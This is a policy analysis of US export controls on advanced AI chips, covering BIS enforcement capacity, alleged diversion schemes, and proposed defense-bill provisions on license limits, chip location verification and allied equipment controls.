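In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American supplier of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties for selling design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Employees in China had used another name for the university, which, as with the alleged orders for Megaspeed, worked only as long as nobody with the authority to stop the sale asked who the customer was.

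Established companies like these have assets to seize, licenses to lose and shareholders who want the case to end. A reseller that exists for only six months and keeps its money abroad has much less to fear from a fine.

### What BIS has to work with

In December 2024, the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked adequate resources to enforce its semiconductor controls, and faulted it for relying too much on companies to police themselves. The inquiry was mainly about American chips in Russian weapons, but the same agents and officers handle AI chips.

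| Resource | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $191 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Budget | $235 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Budget request | $450 million | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Special agents | About 150 | 2024 |
| Export control officers abroad | 11 | 2024 |
| End-use checks | More than 1,500 | Fiscal year 2023 |

Congress has raised BIS's budget by 23 percent since the Senate report. The 2027 request would nearly double it, but Congress has not yet approved the money, and the stopgap law holds spending at about the 2026 level until December 11. The budget also pays for licensing and rule-writing, so not all of any increase goes to enforcement. BIS would also need time to recruit and train new investigators.

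The 1,500 checks took place in about 60 countries and covered every kind of controlled item, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment. According to CNAS, one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. That region includes Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips and through which smugglers have allegedly sent many more.

### Whether more staff would be enough

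More staff would strengthen enforcement, because one officer cannot regularly visit the data centers of Southeast Asia, let alone investigate the companies that supply them. More agents could also follow payments, interview former employees and compare one company's orders with another's records. In the Supermicro case, the alleged diversions went on for more than a year, so a faster investigation might have stopped many shipments.

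But the dummy servers show that more visits alone would not have been enough. Supermicro's auditors and a Commerce officer both went to see the machines. An officer who picked 20 servers at random, had them switched on and checked the chips' built-in identifiers would have been much harder to fool. To run such tests, BIS needs technically trained inspectors and buyers' advance consent, which a license condition could require.

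Other observers focus more on what happens after a chip is resold. Suppose a Texas company gets a license to sell 500 H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor gets its own license to resell them to a Malaysian company, which then sends them to China without a license. The Malaysian company is liable for the illegal reexport, and the distributor may be too if it knew what the buyer planned. But the Texas company, which US authorities can most easily reach, probably hasn't broken any rule.

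Reselling a chip therefore shifts liability to people whom American courts have trouble reaching. Shao is believed to be in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. BIS can put a foreign reseller on the Entity List, but the reseller's owner can set up another company. Tracing the chips through several owners may also take up much of the five years allowed for bringing a case.

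Congress could make the first seller responsible for later diversions, which would give Nvidia and its distributors a strong reason to watch their customers. This would also punish sellers for crimes they could not have prevented, and might lead them to stop selling to small, honest buyers. Requiring sellers to report resales they learn about would be less harsh, though a dishonest buyer would not tell the seller about a resale.

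The known cases suggest that additional BIS staff would do the most good working on large orders, since a few alleged schemes account for most of the documented chips. This evidence is not conclusive, because big schemes may be easier to find. But moving a billion dollars' worth of servers requires warehouses, freight companies, large payments and many people who know about it, so investigators have a realistic chance of uncovering the operation. Even with twice the budget, they would have much less chance of tracing a few dozen chips through a series of small resellers.

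## New export powers in the 2027 defense bill

More investigators would help BIS catch smugglers, but some of the gaps in chip controls come from ECRA itself. Congress may soon fill several of them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the version that negotiators from both houses agreed on, and it reportedly includes three export control acts:

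- The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit BIS's freedom to license chips for China and give Congress a role in those decisions.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways of detecting chips that smugglers have diverted.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on December 8, but both houses still have to pass it and the President has to sign it before it becomes law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote as early as that week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so the three acts have a much better chance of passing as part of this bill than they would alone.

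In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee oversees export controls, agreed to include all three acts in the 2027 bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the new momentum to bipartisan criticism of Huang and Nvidia over possible diversion of chips to China.

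House members offered detailed versions of the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts as amendments in June. Lawmakers later made some changes, according to descriptions of the December text.

### Limits on chip licenses

ECRA doesn't name specific chips, so BIS was able to relax its policy on the H200 in January 2026 without asking Congress, and it could do the same for the far more powerful B300. The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent that by banning sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months after the President signs the defense bill, according to an announcement from the act's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, carried in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Reuters that the ban covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300.

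BIS could still license less advanced chips, but not through blanket approvals. The Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

- reduce American supply or divert factory capacity
- violate existing controls on end uses and end users
- help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely

The January rule on the H200 has similar conditions, but it relies on assurances from the seller. The act would require the department to give those assurances itself, even though BIS has little ability to check who uses a data center in China.

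#### Which chips BIS could license

Brian Mast's version from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how Congress could write chip thresholds into ECRA. It would make BIS refuse all licenses for "restricted" chips going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. BIS could license weaker "covered" chips. Both categories include only chips designed or marketed for data centers:

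| Chip | Deciding feature | BIS's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | TPP of 60,000, above the limit of 21,000 | Must refuse |
| Nvidia H200 | TPP of about 15,800, and on sale before 2026 | May license |
| Nvidia H20 | Memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, above the threshold of 1,400 | May license |
| A new chip first sold in 2027 | TPP of 5,000, above the limit of 4,800 for new chips | Must refuse |

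The memory threshold would fill the gap that BIS left when it controlled the H20 by letter. The stricter limit for new chips would discourage companies from designing more products for the Chinese market. It would also require BIS to refuse a Chinese company a new chip with a third of the H200's computing performance, even though BIS could let the same company buy an H200.

BIS could not change these thresholds until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race against China. A majority of the interagency Operating Committee would then have to approve each change. The committee's chair, a Commerce official, can ordinarily overrule the majority on a license.

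#### What Congress could do about a license

Under Mast's amendment, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving a sale of covered chips. The period would be 60 days for documents sent between July 10 and September 7, dates that overlap with Congress's summer break. The committees would learn the buyer's identity, the quantity, the license conditions and the analysis behind the department's certifications.

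Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution before the 30-day waiting period ended. This power is weak because the President can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019, it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Mast's amendment also sets no fast procedure for a vote, so congressional leaders could let the waiting period end without holding one.

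The disclosure could matter more. Mast had to use a special ECRA power to publish figures on chip licenses in November 2026, months after BIS had approved the licenses. With a month's notice, lawmakers could question a sale before any chips shipped. The President might also be less willing to approve a sale if officials first had to defend it at a hearing.

The certifications affect how much discretion BIS would keep. In June, Mast wanted the department to certify that the government had no information that the buyer had supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Tencent or Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The certification in Banks's announcement covers only existing end-use and end-user controls, under which BIS has already approved sales to both companies. If negotiators replaced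 the broad test with this one, they gave BIS back much of its discretion.

Mast's version would also have canceled existing licenses for covered chips going to countries of concern and barred new ones until two weeks after the department delivered its AI strategy. Because the version set no deadline for the strategy, these provisions could have stopped many of the approved but unshipped sales to China indefinitely. Banks's summary of the final act mentions the strategy but neither the cancellation nor the freeze.

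#### Remote access

According to McGuire, the defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. Like the Remote Access Security Act, this could strengthen the legal basis for the November 2026 rule. How much it helped would depend on whether the requirement also covered chips in the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

### A duty to look for diverted chips

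ECRA lets BIS visit buyers and attach conditions to licenses, but doesn't require BIS to have a way to locate exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to create one.

The proposed requirement has become more flexible since Congress first considered it. The bill introduced in May 2025 gave the department six months to require location verification, which is technology that confirms where a chip is. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year but still required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip could leave the country. Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the one-year deadline but no longer required location verification. A "chip security mechanism" could now be an inspection, a company's statement or a signal from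 the chip, as long as it reliably showed whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department adds.

If the President signed Huizenga's version into law on December 20, 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Date | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|---|
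| 210 days | July 18, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 16, 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | December 20, 2027 | Issue a final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years | December 20, 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then do so annually for three more years |

The schedule leaves about three months to consider comments on the proposed rule and write the final one. The department must consult chipmakers and security experts throughout, so it might struggle to keep to these dates.

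The requirement would cover data center chips and computers under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" entries whenever a company exported, reexported or transferred them abroad. A server already in Malaysia would therefore need a mechanism only if it moved or changed hands in a way that counted as a transfer.

Huizenga's amendment would also let the department record each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand the information needed for this from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips. The record would be similar to the register that Avellar and Grunewald proposed. The amendment does not direct the department to apply any of these requirements to chips in the United States, so it would leave the domestic inventory gap open.

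#### What the department could still decide

The Commerce Department would keep broad discretion. It would have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations, so a cautious report in July would lead to a weak rule in December. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could demand a report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but would not have to.

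It could also waive the requirements after consulting State, Defense and Energy. It would first have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its ECRA powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that escaped the requirements. It would also have to give Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. Courts probably could not enforce these demanding conditions, because the amendment carries over ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

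### How to check where a chip is

Huizenga's amendment names three kinds of check and lets the department accept others that can show "with significant confidence" that no one has diverted the chip.

#### On-site audits and inventories

An auditor could visit Johor, count the chips and compare their identifiers with the export records. Checking every chip takes time, but a random sample can reveal a large diversion. If the operator had sold 100 of the 1,000 chips and put fakes in their place, an auditor who tested 20 at random would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If it had sold only 20, the chance would fall to about 33 percent.

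The test has to involve the chip itself, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before an inspection. An audit also covers only a single day, so an operator that knew the date of the next one could sell chips the day after an audit and have months to prepare an excuse.

#### Company attestations

Under the amendment, a company could instead confirm periodically that it still had all its chips. This option is meant mainly for American companies and their subsidiaries. The company would have to control the chips continuously, including their operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data center in Johor, because it already tracks its equipment and has a lot to lose by lying.

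Accepting a company's attestation is much cheaper than sending an auditor, but the government would rely on the company's records. A dishonest manager's false statement could go unnoticed for years, and senior executives might sign it in good faith. The department could also accept attestations from other companies it considered reliable. The amendment does not explain how those companies would meet the continuous-control condition, which refers only to American companies.

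#### Signal delay

The third check uses the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted computer, which the amendment calls a landmark server. It works like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the right chip.
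4. It measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

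Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore, next to Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fiber. A 10-millisecond reply could not have come from Hainan. Even if the signal traveled by radio, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, a 10-millisecond reply could come from at most 1,500 kilometers away.

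Relaying the questions through a computer in Johor to a chip in Shenzhen would not help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel some 2,600 kilometers each way, which takes at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. To cheat, the smuggler would have to break into the landmark server or copy the chip's secret key so that a computer in Johor could answer in its place.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Congestion or a damaged cable can delay the signal, so a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond may still be in Johor. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, but it might also be broken or in storage. The method also works badly near borders. A server in Hanoi is less than 1,000 kilometers from Shenzhen, so a 10-millisecond reply to that server could come from either Vietnam or China. Using several servers narrows the area only if some of them are close to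 the chip.

None of the three checks is designed to reveal who is using a chip. An operator in Johor could pass all of them while renting every chip to a company in Shanghai.

### Whether the mandate is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has objected that such mandates may be infeasible. The objection is strongest for checks that rely on signals. Some data centers keep their servers off the public internet for security, so their chips could not answer a landmark server without a new connection. A large network would also produce false alarms. If 100,000 chips had to answer once a day and 0.1 percent failed for innocent reasons, someone would have to investigate 100 failures a day.

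Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who helped develop the original bill, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's work supports his claim. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from signal delay and had been demonstrating it privately for months. The software would work first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features than older ones.

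This is good evidence that a basic location check can work on new chips when the owner cooperates. It is weaker evidence that the check would work against smugglers, who would try to disable the software or steal a key. But an imperfect check would still be useful. If 900 of an operator's 1,000 chips responded normally, BIS would know to ask about the other 100.

The other main objection concerns security. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down a hospital or a bank.

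Foreign buyers might avoid chips they think the American government could track. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Buyers in Malaysia or the Emirates might have similar worries and turn to Huawei. American companies would then lose sales, and BIS would know less about where computing power is.

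Supporters can reply that checking a chip's location does not require a way to turn it off or see what it is computing. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or devices that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Supporters also argue that better tracking could make exports easier. The August 2025 version anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to foreign partners, and Huizenga's amendment requires the department to consider relaxing controls on chips that have security mechanisms.

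These replies address the objection to kill switches better than they address the worry about foreign customers, some of whom may distrust any connection to an American server. But buyers who dislike signal checks could accept inspections instead if the department allowed it. Because the amendment permits several kinds of check, the industry would struggle to argue that the whole mandate was infeasible. Its objections would apply mainly to a department rule requiring location software everywhere.

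### Allied controls on chipmaking equipment

Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2, 2026. The bill concerns the machines that make chips.

BIS's 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, whose own export laws are narrower than US rules in some areas. ECRA sets no deadline for eliminating these differences.

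American toolmakers complain that this leaves them with stricter rules than their foreign competitors. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, adds that China can get around restrictions on particular companies by buying through front companies. For example, if BIS barred sales to one advanced factory in Shanghai, a new company could order the same machine for an older factory nearby and pass it on. A ban on selling the machine to anyone in China would make this much harder, but it would also cut off factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

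Earlier versions of the act combined such bans with a deadline for allies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill covered immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which are older technology than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines but can still make fairly advanced chips. It also restricted five Chinese chip companies by statute, so BIS could not have lifted those restrictions on its own. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States expanded its foreign direct product rule. If the law had been signed on December 20, 2026, the deadline would have been May 19, 2027. Lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on machines that etch silicon at very low temperatures.

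The version for an April committee meeting in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require agency heads to begin seeking countrywide controls from allied governments as soon as the act became law. The agencies could decide that a machine on the act's list was not a "chokepoint" (equipment that China could not easily replace), but they would have to explain their method to Congress and certify that they had no information to the contrary. This would leave them some discretion while making it harder to exempt a machine just to avoid a dispute with an ally.

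McGuire said the negotiators had softened the act but kept a mandatory ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can still buy. This could affect the Netherlands even if the Dutch government changed nothing, because ASML gets the light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. ASML might have a Dutch license for a sale to China but be unable to make the sale without breaking American law.

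ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* links the act to lawmakers' frustration with the Trump administration, which stopped the yearly updates to chip controls that BIS had made under Biden. A statutory duty would make the controls less dependent on each administration's China policy. It would also leave American diplomats less to bargain with, since they could not offer the Dutch or Japanese governments an exemption that Congress had ruled out. Those governments might adopt their own controls to keep the decisions in their hands, as the sponsors hope, or they might resist a deadline from a foreign legislature.
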